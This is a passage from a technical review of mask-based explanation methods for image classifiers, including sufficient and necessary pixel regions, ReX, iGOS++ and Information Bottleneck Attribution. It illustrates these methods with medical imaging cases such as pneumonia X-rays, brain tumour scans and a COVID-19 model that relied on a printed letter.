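Such pixel sets could result from a flaw in the explanation method. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search might happen to find a set that produces the same prediction, even if the prediction for the whole photograph depends on the object. The sets could also result from a flaw in the model, which may have learned patterns that are common in the dataset but unrelated to the object. Carter and colleagues argue that the model is at fault, and their main evidence is the retraining experiment.

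Four people also classified 100 of the images. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% right on whole images. The pixels therefore mean little to people, although the participants had no practice with such images. This result fits both explanations, because an accidental trigger would also look meaningless.

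Retraining seems to provide better evidence. New networks trained on only the chosen pixels did about as well as those trained on whole images. If the pixels worked only because of a quirk in one network, a new network should not be able to learn the classes from them.

However, the choice of pixels can reveal the predicted class. Suppose the search kept pixels near the top whenever the first network predicted "ship" and near the bottom whenever it predicted "car". A new network could then infer that class from the positions alone. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines label leakage as occurring when knowing that a method selected certain features changes the probability of a label beyond what the features' values already imply. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation built from the predicted class can make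 that class look more likely than it is. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class to choose pixels in both the training and test images.

One of the paper's results suggests that leakage occurred. A ResNet20 trained on whole images reached 92.5% accuracy, but one trained on only the 5% of pixels chosen by the more accurate ResNet18 reached 94.9%. Removing pixels should not make a network more accurate, so the selection most likely passed on some of the information that ResNet18 had extracted from the whole image.

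Random pixels can't leak the label in this way, yet new networks still reached 50% to 54% accuracy with them. On the larger photographs, a new Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random 10% of the pixels and 71.4% with the chosen 10%. Sparse pixels therefore contain information about the class, but this does not show that the original network used it when it classified the whole photograph.

The sets also transferred badly between networks. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of images reduced to the pixels chosen with it, but another ResNet18 trained from a different random start classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns can support the same predictions. The drop is also consistent with the search finding quirks of a particular network.

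The location of the pixels also depended on the search. For ResNet20, the pixels clustered along the bottom border, but they moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. On the same small photographs, the faster gradient-based search favoured the edges. This weakens the conclusion that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds, because the evidence came from the faster search.

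Other results suggest that the sets are small at least partly because of the model. Correcting the networks' overconfidence increased ResNet18's average set size only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. Training with a random fifth of the pixels missing made the sets larger and raised the same network's accuracy on corrupted photographs from 75.1% to 80.4%. It would be hard to explain why the training change affected both set size and accuracy if the sets were small only because of the search.

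The model's near-certain answers to images that contain almost nothing are therefore a fault, but the experiments do not establish that its answers for ordinary photographs depend on those dots.

Restricting the search to larger regions makes meaningless sets less likely. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) uses a coarse grid for this reason, and extremal perturbations require smooth masks. But if a network does rely on scattered pixels, these restrictions can hide that. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking regions may make people think a model works as intended when it doesn't.

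### More than one sufficient region

Even a search that returns recognisable regions may find only one of several. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens on 50,000 photographs. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and called a region sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the original confidence. Their beam search built up to 15 candidate regions at once, adding a patch to each and keeping the best. In about 80% of the photographs, it found a sufficient region of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the image.

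The search found at least two sufficient regions with no patch in common in 18% of the photographs, and in 31% when two regions could share one patch. A later paper, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), gives about 30% for 5,000 photographs, also allowing one shared patch. Shitole and colleagues also report an average of about two non-overlapping regions per photograph, but their own percentages imply about 1.2. Since the search can miss regions, 18% is probably an underestimate for this network and grid.

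When an image has redundant evidence, as in the two-lung X-ray, the area penalty discourages a preservation method from marking more than one cue. Trędowicz and colleagues show this with 14 photographs of several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. SEAMS marked only one or a few of the objects, which they describe as a direct consequence of looking for sufficient evidence.

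Showing several regions can help people predict what a network will do. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students ten questions each about which of two partly covered photographs would get the higher confidence. Students who saw a single heat map answered 5.3 or 5.4 questions correctly on average, hardly better than guessing. Those who saw a graph of up to three sufficient regions, which also showed the confidence after removing individual patches, got 8.6 right. However, the full graph nearly contained the answers, and students who saw only the sufficient regions did significantly worse than those who saw the full graph.

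*MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026) applies this idea to medical images and returns a range of regions instead of one. It divides pictures of blood cells and skin lesions into about 100 segments and searches for sets of segments that offer different trade-offs between size and confidence. In one picture of a skin cancer, keeping only the five segments that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence from 0.99 to almost zero. MOXIE's range of sets shows how much more of the picture the model needs to make the same prediction. But the larger sets may just extend the smaller ones, so the range does not necessarily reveal a separate cue.

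### When one sufficient region is enough

A developer may need only one sufficient region to reject a model. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appear in photographs when dermatologists already suspect cancer. If the model still predicts "cancer" when only the ruler is kept, the developer has found a serious fault, whatever else the model uses. A radiologist checking a positive result may also need only one region, because one clear sign of pneumonia can justify the diagnosis.

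A single region is much weaker evidence that a model is sound. Even if the mask marks a real opacity in the lung, a hospital's printed marker in the corner may also be enough to preserve the prediction. The search may have selected the opacity only because it was smaller or scored slightly higher.

A mask that marks only the smallest sufficient region can also mislead a doctor about how a disease is changing. If both lungs show pneumonia, the mask might mark the left lung on Monday and the right lung on Friday, even though the patient's condition has not changed. If the doctor decides that the marked shadow is only a fold in the patient's clothing, the model would still predict pneumonia from the other lung. Removing the marked region and searching again, as SIS does, would reveal the second sign in this case.

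## Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

A sufficient region can leave out evidence, and a necessary one may not support the prediction by itself, so one response is to look for a region that passes both tests. In the two-lung X-ray, where either opacity is enough for the prediction, the smallest such region covers both opacities. The whole image always passes both tests unless a blank image gets the same prediction, so the difficulty is finding a small region. Even a small region that passes both can omit something the model can use. In the toy model that needs A with either B or C, A and B together pass both tests, even though C could replace B.

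### One mask for both tests

Dabkowski and Gal called the two kinds of region the "smallest sufficient region" and the "smallest destroying region", and looked for a single mask that would serve as both. If $x_m$ is the image that keeps the region and $x_{1-m}$ is the image that removes it, their objective is

$$\lambda_1\,\text{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\bar m - \log p_c(x_m) + \lambda_3\, p_c(x_{1-m})^{\lambda_4}.$$

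The first term penalises roughness and the second penalises the average mask value $\bar m$, which measures the size of the region. The third term falls when the kept region makes the class more probable, and the fourth falls when the rest of the image makes it less probable. The fourth term has weight $\lambda_3 = 5$ and exponent $\lambda_4 = 0.3$. Because the exponent is small, removing the last traces of evidence still lowers the term substantially. If the probability after removal drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the term falls from 2.51 to 0.63, but without the exponent it would fall only from 0.5 to 0.005.

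They trained a second network on 250,000 photographs to predict the mask from a photograph and a class name. It could process more than 100 photographs per second. When they always supplied the correct class during training, the network marked the dominant object regardless of the class name. They therefore supplied a false class 30% of the time, and for those examples they penalised only the mask's area, so the best mask was empty. They also switched the replacement at random between strong blur and a noisy constant colour, which made it harder for the masks to exploit one kind of replacement.

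For GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around the masks failed to match the object in 36.9% of photographs, compared with 43.1% for the 2017 deletion game and 46.3% for a box in the centre. Dabkowski and Gal also introduced the crop score that Chang and colleagues later used, which rewards a small crop that the classifier still recognises. The masks scored 0.318, where lower is better, compared with 0.645 for the central box and 0.284 for boxes drawn by people. Neither measurement tests necessity, because matching a box does not involve the classifier and the crop score only measures what happens when the region is kept.

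Dabkowski and Gal prefer a trained network because searching separately for each image overfits to that image and produces artifacts. But a network trained on typical photographs may mark the object even when the classifier relied on something else. They acknowledge that the network may have its own biases.

### A printed letter on COVID-19 X-rays

*iGOS++* (2020) extends I-GOS and returns to a separate search for each image. It learns one mask for deletion and another for preservation, and optimises their product for both purposes. In both masks a value near 0 marks an important pixel, so the deletion test applies the mask directly and the preservation test applies its inverse. The product is near 0 wherever either mask is (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, for example), so the combined region includes every pixel that either mask marks strongly.

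The researchers trained a network on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, then applied the method to it. Some heat maps centred on printed characters, such as the letter "R", instead of the lungs. Grad-CAM had highlighted only the general chest area, because its map is too coarse to single out a letter. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a later paper from the same group, the researchers then confirmed that the network classified some patients as having COVID-19 from the printed character alone. The character was therefore sufficient for those predictions. Showing that it was also necessary would require covering it, leaving the lungs visible and seeing the prediction change.

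After the researchers cleaned the data, the network's recall, the share of true cases it found, rose from 91.85% to 94.49%, so the share it missed fell by about a third. Its precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, barely changed, from 95.75% to 95.70%, although the abstract of *iGOS++* reports that both improved. Recall may have risen because a network that relies on a letter misses patients whose X-rays don't have it. These totals don't show how many of the original predictions depended on the letter.

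### Causal definitions

Kelly and Chockler use exact definitions instead of a weighted sum. These definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular events. Their causal model comes from an earlier paper, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024). It has one switch for each pixel, which shows the original pixel when on and the replacement when off. The model outputs 1 if the classifier gives the resulting image the same class as the original, and 0 otherwise.

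A set of pixels is sufficient if turning on only its switches makes the output 1, and necessary if turning off only its switches makes the output 0. A complete set passes both tests, and no smaller part of it passes both.

Causal language avoids a confusion that comes from logic. In logic, if an opacity is necessary for an answer, then the answer is sufficient for the opacity. Watson and colleagues point out that causal relations do not reverse this way, and a classifier's answer doesn't cause the opacity.

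The switches are independent, so turning one off does not affect the other pixels. Chockler and colleagues argue that this assumption is accurate for images, not just convenient. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but covering part of a picture leaves the rest unchanged. Their tests therefore measure how the model responds to an altered input.

### Explanations in logic

Researchers in formal logic use two closely related notions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. This is the strict kind of sufficiency that Bassan and colleagues use. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change while the rest stay fixed.

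Kelly and Chockler prove that a set is an abductive explanation exactly when it is minimal among the sets that are sufficient under every possible replacement. However, their experiments replace masked pixels with a single constant, so the sets they find are not guaranteed to be abductive explanations.

Contrastive explanations correspond to necessary sets, except that the new values can be anything. Kelly and Chockler's lemma matches them with sufficient sets instead, which appears to be a mistake. In the two-lung X-ray, the left opacity is sufficient, but masking it alone does not change the prediction. One of their captions also calls a contrastive explanation "necessary".

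A complete list of either kind of explanation is enough to work out the other. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* recounts that Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that overlap every abductive explanation, and vice versa. If the left opacity and the right opacity are the only abductive explanations, the only contrastive explanation is the pair, since nothing smaller overlaps both.

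A complete list is rarely possible because even checking a single set is hard. Chockler and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set is minimally sufficient is co-NP-complete, and Kelly and Chockler extended this to necessary and complete sets. When the answer to a co-NP problem is no, there is a proof that is quick to check, such as a smaller part of the set that also preserves the prediction. Confirming that a set is minimal may require ruling out every smaller part, and a set of 2,173 pixels has about 10⁶⁵⁴ of them. No algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, so researchers use approximations.

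### ReX and the greedy search

Both groups use ReX, a program that ranks pixels by their "responsibility" for the prediction and needs only the classifier's output. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and test the 14 ways of keeping some but not all of them.
2. For each rectangle, find the smallest combination that includes it, preserves the prediction and contains no unneeded rectangle. If the combination has $k$ rectangles, the responsibility is $1/k$.
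3. Divide the rectangles that have some responsibility into four again and repeat, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
4. Start again from other random divisions and average the results.

*You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives the example of a part that is sufficient alone, which has a responsibility of 1, and a set of five parts that are sufficient only together, which have 1/5 each. If the two opacities in the X-ray fall in different rectangles, each rectangle gets a responsibility of 1, so the ranking gives them equal credit. (The pseudocode in Chockler and colleagues computes responsibility from the number of masked parts, which can give different values, but their definition and their worked example follow the rule above.)

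To extract a sufficient set, ReX adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the model predicts the original class. Kelly and Chockler find complete sets by adding a second image to this procedure. Each time they insert a pixel into the blank image, they remove it from a copy of the original photograph, so each original pixel appears in exactly one of the two images. The inserted pixels are sufficient once the first image gets the original class, and they are also necessary if the second image has lost it. The procedure can also require the first image to reach a chosen share $\delta$ of the original confidence.

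The search is fast, taking about 6 seconds per photograph for ResNet-50, but it uses a single ranking of pixels to find a region that is both sufficient and necessary. The pixels that restore a prediction quickly when added are not always the ones that destroy it quickly when removed, so the result can be much larger than the smallest complete set.

The replacement value also affects the result. ReX masks pixels with 0 by default, but *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes that ReX applies this value after the network's preprocessing, so masked pixels are not necessarily black. If the preprocessing subtracts an average colour, for example, they take that colour. The same paper states that virtually every masked image is unlike the training data, which leaves ReX open to missingness bias.

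### The ladybug and the newt

Greedy searches are harder to trust because classifiers are not always monotonic. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, adding a few pixels to a sufficient set changed the answer to "eft". The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in the caption and 20 in the text, both tiny fractions of the image's 50,176 pixels. ResNet-50's confidence in "ladybug" was only 0.46 even for the whole photograph.

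Competition between classes alone can explain such a reversal. Suppose the small set gives "ladybug" a score of 2.0 and "eft" a score of 1.9. If the extra pixels add 0.1 to the ladybug score and 0.3 to the eft score, "eft" becomes the prediction, at 2.2 to 2.1, even though the ladybug score has also risen. The rest of the photograph can then raise the ladybug score enough to reverse the result again.

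Non-monotonicity also determines whether sufficient and necessary regions have to overlap. Kelly and Chockler's proof that they always do for a monotonic classifier is short:

- Suppose that a sufficient region $S$ and a necessary region $N$ share no pixels, so that removing $N$ leaves all of $S$ in place.
- By monotonicity, the image without $N$ still gets the original prediction, which contradicts the assumption that $N$ is necessary.

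This can fail without monotonicity, as the ladybug photograph shows. Let $S$ be the small set classified as "ladybug", and let $N$ be everything except $S$ and the few added pixels. Removing $N$ changes the classification to "eft", so $N$ is necessary even though it does not overlap $S$. The lemma holds for every classifier if $S$ preserves the prediction regardless of which other pixels are visible, because removing pixels outside $S$ then cannot change the prediction.

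### How large the sets are

Kelly and Chockler tested three networks on three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. The sufficient sets from ReX averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. When they used LIME to rank the pixels, the average was 7,036.5, about 14%. Grad-CAM's rankings led to sets of about 2,561 pixels on ResNet-50 but 30,465 on the transformer Swin, more than half of the image.

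Complete sets that reproduce the original confidence to four decimal places took up about 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. The sizes are similar, so they probably depend more on the requirement for an exact match than on how good each method's ranking is.

A set of pixels that preserves the network's answer can differ greatly from one that preserves its confidence, as one photograph of a washbasin shows. The network gave the whole photograph a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set was very small and still produced the answer "washbasin", but with a confidence of only 0.04, which was enough to rank first among 1,000 categories. The complete set had a confidence of 0.757, and removing it changed the answer to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, the search had to add pixels until it had kept 82% of the image.

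Necessity can be just as weak a condition if it only requires the model's answer to change. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, removing the complete set, which appears to centre on the muzzle, changed the answer to "guenon", another monkey. The removed pixels distinguished the two, but most of the evidence that the animal was a monkey presumably remained.

### Between sufficient and necessary

Bharti, Yi and Sulam combine their two graded tests into one objective in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. If $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ is the gap between the original score and the average score with only the region kept, and $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ is the gap between the baseline and the average score with the region removed, they look for a region of limited size that minimises

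$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S).$$

At $\alpha=1$ only sufficiency counts, and at $\alpha=0$ only necessity does. If the weighted sum of the two gaps is $\epsilon$, the sufficiency gap is at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and the necessity gap is at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$, because neither term can be negative. With equal weights and a sum of 0.05, neither gap can exceed 0.1.

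They prove their own version of the overlap lemma without assuming that the whole classifier is monotonic. They need only assume that every larger region containing $S$ is also sufficient, or that every larger region containing $N$ is also necessary. In the first case, suppose that $S$ and $N$ do not overlap. The image without $N$ contains $S$, so its score is within $\epsilon$ of the original score. Since $N$ is necessary, the same score is also within $\epsilon$ of the baseline score. The original and baseline scores therefore differ by at most $2\epsilon$. With an original score of 0.9 and a baseline score of 0.1, this is impossible for any tolerance below 0.4, so the regions must overlap.

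This necessity test would be harder to pass in the colobus monkey example, because the score has to fall to that of an uninformative image, not just below another class's. On 20 brain scans with haemorrhages, Bharti and colleagues found that several established heat-map methods identified sufficient regions but none identified necessary ones. Masks optimised for both properties passed both tests but were larger.

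The second image experiment used a network that detects smiles in photographs of faces. The sufficient region was the mouth. When a generator kept everything else and redrew the mouth, it consistently drew another smile, so the mouth was not necessary. The necessary region also included the dimples and eyes. When the generator redrew all of these, about half of the faces had no smile.

This result depends on the generator. The dimples and eyes may belong to the necessary region because the network uses them, or only because the generator would redraw the smile from them if they were left in place. Replacing the mouth with a neutral one while leaving the eyes unchanged would help distinguish these explanations.

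### Brain scans

In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) tested ReX and four other methods on a network that detects brain tumours. The scans came from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. A radiologist had outlined the tumours. Of the 3,929 two-dimensional slices, 1,370 showed a tumour. Blake and colleagues excluded the 118 of these in which the network had missed the tumour, which left 1,252.

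For every method, they compared a region sufficient for the answer "tumour" with the radiologist's outline. The Dice coefficient is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. Their penalised Dice coefficient is the average of the Dice coefficient, a score for the distance between the centres, and the ratio of the smaller area to the larger. In the table, 1 is the best possible value in every column.

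| Method | Separate areas | Dice | Penalised Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.45 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.08 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, which estimates Shapley values | 11.96 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| RISE, which averages scores over random masks | 2.64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 2.41 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

ReX did best on all three measures, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The penalised score can be too high for a region that misses the tumour entirely. If such a region is the right size and its centre is half the maximum distance away, it scores (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5, close to ReX's average, whereas its ordinary Dice coefficient would be 0. Blake and colleagues also used mostly default settings, and their team included developers of ReX. RISE's masks covered only about 10% of the image, so the model still classified 77% of the masked scans as "tumour", which gave RISE little information.

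Agreement with a radiologist is also an imperfect test of whether an explanation describes the network. Blake and colleagues found that the network treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, possibly because both have sharp edges. A region that marked an eyeball for this reason would be a correct explanation, but it would lower the agreement score. Some of ReX's regions ended in a straight line partway through a tumour because ReX searched with a square box and stopped once the box contained enough of the tumour to preserve the prediction. Such a region is acceptable as a sufficient region but not as an outline of the disease.

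### Changing a healthy result

Blake and colleagues left out scans classified as healthy because it is unclear what an explanation of a negative result should contain. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, approach these scans by asking what small change would make the classifier predict disease. They use ReX in advance to find a sufficient or complete set for each training image that the classifier calls diseased. For a new image classified as healthy, the method then does the following:

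1. Find the most similar diseased image and the pixel values in its stored set.
2. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of that set's centre.
3. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest stored value, and run the classifier.
4. Take larger steps until the prediction changes or the image differs too much from the original. If the prediction has not changed, try a larger rectangle.
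5. Smooth the outline of the altered area.

They tested this on 560 brain slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. An attempt succeeded if it changed the prediction and kept the image within a set distance of the original. One of their distance measures, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. With complete sets, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain slices at an LPIPS limit of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images at a limit of 0.48.

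At these limits it did better than two generative methods, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN also usually changed the prediction on the brain slices, but its images differed much more from the originals and were unusually similar to each other. On the skin images, the two generative methods and pasting in the stored complete set all had higher success rates once larger changes were allowed.

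A method that alters one rectangle and stops as soon as the prediction changes naturally keeps the edited image close to the original. Generative methods redraw the image and also aim for realism. Kelly and colleagues argue that realism matters less for an audit, because an implausible edit that changes the diagnosis still reveals a weakness in the classifier. They also prefer not to use a second trained model, because its biases could be mistaken for the classifier's.

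The causal sets' contribution is less clear. The method uses their pixel values and central position but discards how the pixels are arranged. Tumours are bright on these brain scans, so the method may often work by brightening a patch. Kelly and colleagues do not report a test with arbitrary bright values in the same rectangle, which would show whether the stored values matter. They also leave for future work whether clinicians find the altered images useful.

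## Measuring how much information a region supplies

Area is a crude measure of how much of an image a network needs, because a small nodule can matter more to a diagnosis than a large patch of clear lung. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) instead measures, in bits, how much information the network needs. Its method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), adds noise inside a trained network and searches for the smallest amount of information that still produces the right class.

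### Noise in a feature map

A convolutional network turns an image into a series of feature maps. Each feature map is a stack of grids, called channels, and each number in a grid measures how strongly some learned pattern appears at that position. For ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues used a layer with 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, or about 400,000 numbers. If $R$ is this feature map, IBA replaces it with

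$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

and runs the remaining layers on $Z$. The mask $\lambda$ (earlier formulas used this letter for a penalty weight) has a value between 0 and 1 for every number in $R$. At 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at 0 only the noise $\varepsilon$ passes. The noise comes from a bell curve with the mean and variance that the feature has over many ordinary images, which keeps the input to the later layers roughly in its usual range.

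The search minimises

$$-\log p_c(Z) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I,$$

where $p_c(Z)$ is the probability of the chosen class and $\mathcal{L}_I$ is an estimate of the information that passes through the mask. A larger $\beta$ lets less information through. Schulz and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to $10/k$, where $k$ is the number of features, so the loss includes ten times the average cost per feature. With natural logarithms, saving 0.01 per feature is then worth a fall in the class probability from 1 to about 0.90.

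### The cost of one feature

To find the cost of a feature, IBA compares two bell curves. One describes $Z$ when the feature's value is known, and the other describes pure noise. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the curves are identical and positive otherwise. For a feature that lies $t$ standard deviations from its average, it comes to

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2t^2 - 1}{2}\right] \text{ bits}.$$

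A feature two standard deviations above its average supplies 1.18 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 4.94 bits at $\lambda = 0.9$. It supplies no information at $\lambda = 0$, and the amount grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1. A feature exactly at its average supplies only 0.46 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$, so unusual features supply more information at the same $\lambda$.

These bits measure how much of the feature map gets through, not how much a region reveals about the class. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes at most about 10 bits. In one of Schulz and colleagues' heat maps, the faces of some monkeys get up to 3 bits per pixel, so four pixels at that level would total 12 bits.

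### The search

IBA needs the mean and variance of each feature, which someone can estimate once for the whole network. For each image, the search then works as follows:

1. Start with $\lambda \approx 0.993$ everywhere, so that almost everything passes.
2. Make ten copies of the feature map, add different noise to each, and run the rest of the network.
3. Average the loss and adjust the mask with one step of Adam. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, for 100 noisy copies in all.
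4. Compute the cost of every feature and add up the channels at each position.
5. Enlarge the 28 × 28 result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values.

The search also blurs the mask slightly at every step. Without the blur, the mask develops a grid pattern, because some layers skip part of their input.

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each of 11,849 photographs with fairly small objects, they took as many of the highest-ranked pixels as a box around the object contained, and measured the share that fell inside the box. On ResNet-50 the share was 0.620 for IBA and 0.468 for the next best method. IBA also did best in three of four tests that removed image tiles in order of importance, but its lead was small (0.582 against 0.555 in one case), and they had tuned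 its settings on that kind of test.

The mask also changed some of the network's predictions. ResNet-50 normally classified 76.0% of the images correctly, but 98.4% with the optimised masks at $\beta = 10/k$. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the removal of evidence against the class. For at least 22% of the images, therefore, the mask changed a wrong label to the right one. The heat map for such an image explains a prediction that the network makes only with the noise in place.

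### What zero bits guarantee

An exact calculation of the information would need the overall distribution of $Z$, written $P(Z)$, which depends on every feature map the network could produce. IBA uses the bell curve of the noise, $Q(Z)$, as a substitute, and treats all the features as independent. The two are related by

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[D(P(Z|R)\,\|\,Q(Z))\bigr] - D\bigl(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\bigr),$$

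where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. IBA computes the first term and ignores the second. Since a divergence is never negative, the estimate can be too high but never too low.

The error appears even with a single feature. Suppose its values are normally distributed and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for every image. The mixture then has half the variance of the original feature, so $Q(Z)$ is too wide. The formula gives an average of 0.64 bits, but the true information is 0.5 bits.

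The estimate is an upper limit on the information an area supplies, so if it is zero, the true amount must also be zero. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the network does not need such an area for the correct classification. By contrast, they note, other attribution methods might give a locomotive a low score without guaranteeing that the network ignores it. A positive estimate does not guarantee that the network uses an area, because the true amount could still be zero.

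The guarantee also depends on the prediction staying the same when noise is added. At $\beta = 100/k$, only 42.7% of the images were still classified correctly. For the rest, a value of zero does not show that the area was unnecessary. In practice, values are close to zero rather than exactly zero, and small amounts of information can add up over a large area.

A value of zero applies to a position in the feature map, not strictly to the pixels beneath it. Each feature in a middle layer responds to an image patch much wider than one grid square, so a feature next to a zero area can still carry information about the pixels there.

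Schulz and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. They show that the network can make its prediction without information from a zero-bit area, but it might still use that information in the original image, where no noise is added.

"Not necessary" also has a slightly different meaning in IBA than under the earlier definition, which removes one region and keeps everything else. IBA removes all the zero-bit regions together and weakens other features too. In Model 4, the toy model that answers "yes" when an odd number of three regions is present, a mask could keep A and replace B and C with noise. If the noise acts like absence, the answer remains "yes" and B gets zero bits. But removing B alone from the full image changes the answer to "no", so B is necessary under the earlier definition. This cannot happen with a monotonic classifier, because restoring the other regions never undoes the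 prediction.

### Two redundant signs

In the two-lung X-ray, suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 if it detects either opacity and 0.1 if it detects neither. Suppose also that letting one opacity through the mask adds 0.5 to the loss. The totals are:

| What passes | Prediction term | Information term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither opacity | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| One opacity | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
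| Both opacities | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1.11 |

The best mask keeps one opacity and assigns the other zero bits, which is correct in the sense that the model doesn't need the second opacity to make its prediction. But the second opacity is still informative about the model's output, as each region is in Model 1, which follows the same rule. A doctor would be wrong to take "zero bits" to mean that the second opacity contains no information.

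Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that an image with several copies of an object contains redundant evidence, some of which IBA may discard. Which of the two opacities IBA keeps could depend on small differences in penalty or on the random noise. The search starts from a mask that keeps everything and runs for only ten steps, so it may also stop before fully removing either opacity.

IBA is therefore a preservation method, as Khakzar and colleagues pointed out in 2021 before reversing it into a deletion method, Inverse IBA. Its loss has the same structure as Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, but IBA edits features rather than pixels and measures what is kept in bits rather than by area. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, also lists IBA as a mask-based method. Although the objective uses mutual information, the resulting map need not show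 every informative region.

### InputIBA

Enlarging a 28 × 28 grid produces a blurry heat map. Moving the bottleneck to an earlier layer, where the grid is finer, would sharpen the map but make the estimate of the information worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show this with a photograph of a broom in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. As they moved IBA towards the first layer of VGG-16, the heat map became almost uniform and the broom faded from it.

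The independence assumption helps explain the failure. Suppose ten neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, and the mask mixes each one equally with its own noise. Together they carry about 1.7 bits, because each extra copy mainly helps average out the noise. IBA would count 0.64 bits for each, or 6.4 bits in total. Neighbouring pixels are usually very similar, so IBA greatly overestimates the information kept when an object is preserved at the pixel level.

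Zhang and colleagues' method, InputIBA, starts from a deep layer, where the bell curve is a better approximation, and works back to the pixels:

1. Run ordinary IBA on a deep layer to get the best noisy feature map, $Z^*$.
2. Learn a mask $\lambda_G$ and noise for the pixels, so that the noisy image produces feature maps distributed like $Z^*$ when it reaches that layer. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the two kinds of feature map apart, and the mask improves until they are hard to distinguish.
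3. Solve the bottleneck problem again on the pixels with a new mask $\Lambda$, using the result of step 2 as the reference for the information cost. The final $\Lambda$ is the heat map.

With this reference, keeping a pixel that step 2 has already selected adds few bits. For a pixel two standard deviations above its average and $\Lambda = 0.5$, the amount is 1.18 bits if $\lambda_G = 0$, as in ordinary IBA. It falls to 0.12 bits if $\lambda_G = 0.8$, and to zero if $\lambda_G = 1$. IBA's guarantee therefore does not apply to these values, since a pixel with $\lambda_G = 1$ adds zero bits however much of it passes.

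InputIBA also depends on IBA's choice in the deep layer. If IBA keeps only the right opacity in the two-lung X-ray, step 2 selects pixels that reproduce it, and step 3 then heavily penalizes restoring the left one. The map becomes sharper but will probably still omit the left opacity.

On 2,000 photographs, InputIBA had a deletion score of 0.045, compared with 0.090 for IBA and 0.135 for extremal perturbations (lower is better). Its insertion score of 0.710 was no better than IBA's 0.713. InputIBA's finer map produces a scattered pattern of removal, which can itself disturb the network and may explain part of the improvement in deletion.

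Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each map's attribution fell inside the object's bounding box. InputIBA scored 0.476, guided backpropagation 0.421 and IBA 0.356. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, scored higher than IBA even though Zhang and colleagues describe it as reconstructing image features rather than explaining predictions, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a map explains the model.

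InputIBA took 24 seconds per image. Its advantage over IBA was clearer in a test on film reviews with a recurrent network, which reads words in order. IBA gave nearly every word high importance in that test, because positions in the network's hidden layer don't correspond neatly to single words.

### Choosing a layer

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) adapted IBA to text models, and *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) adapted it to video models, but the choice of layer remained a problem.

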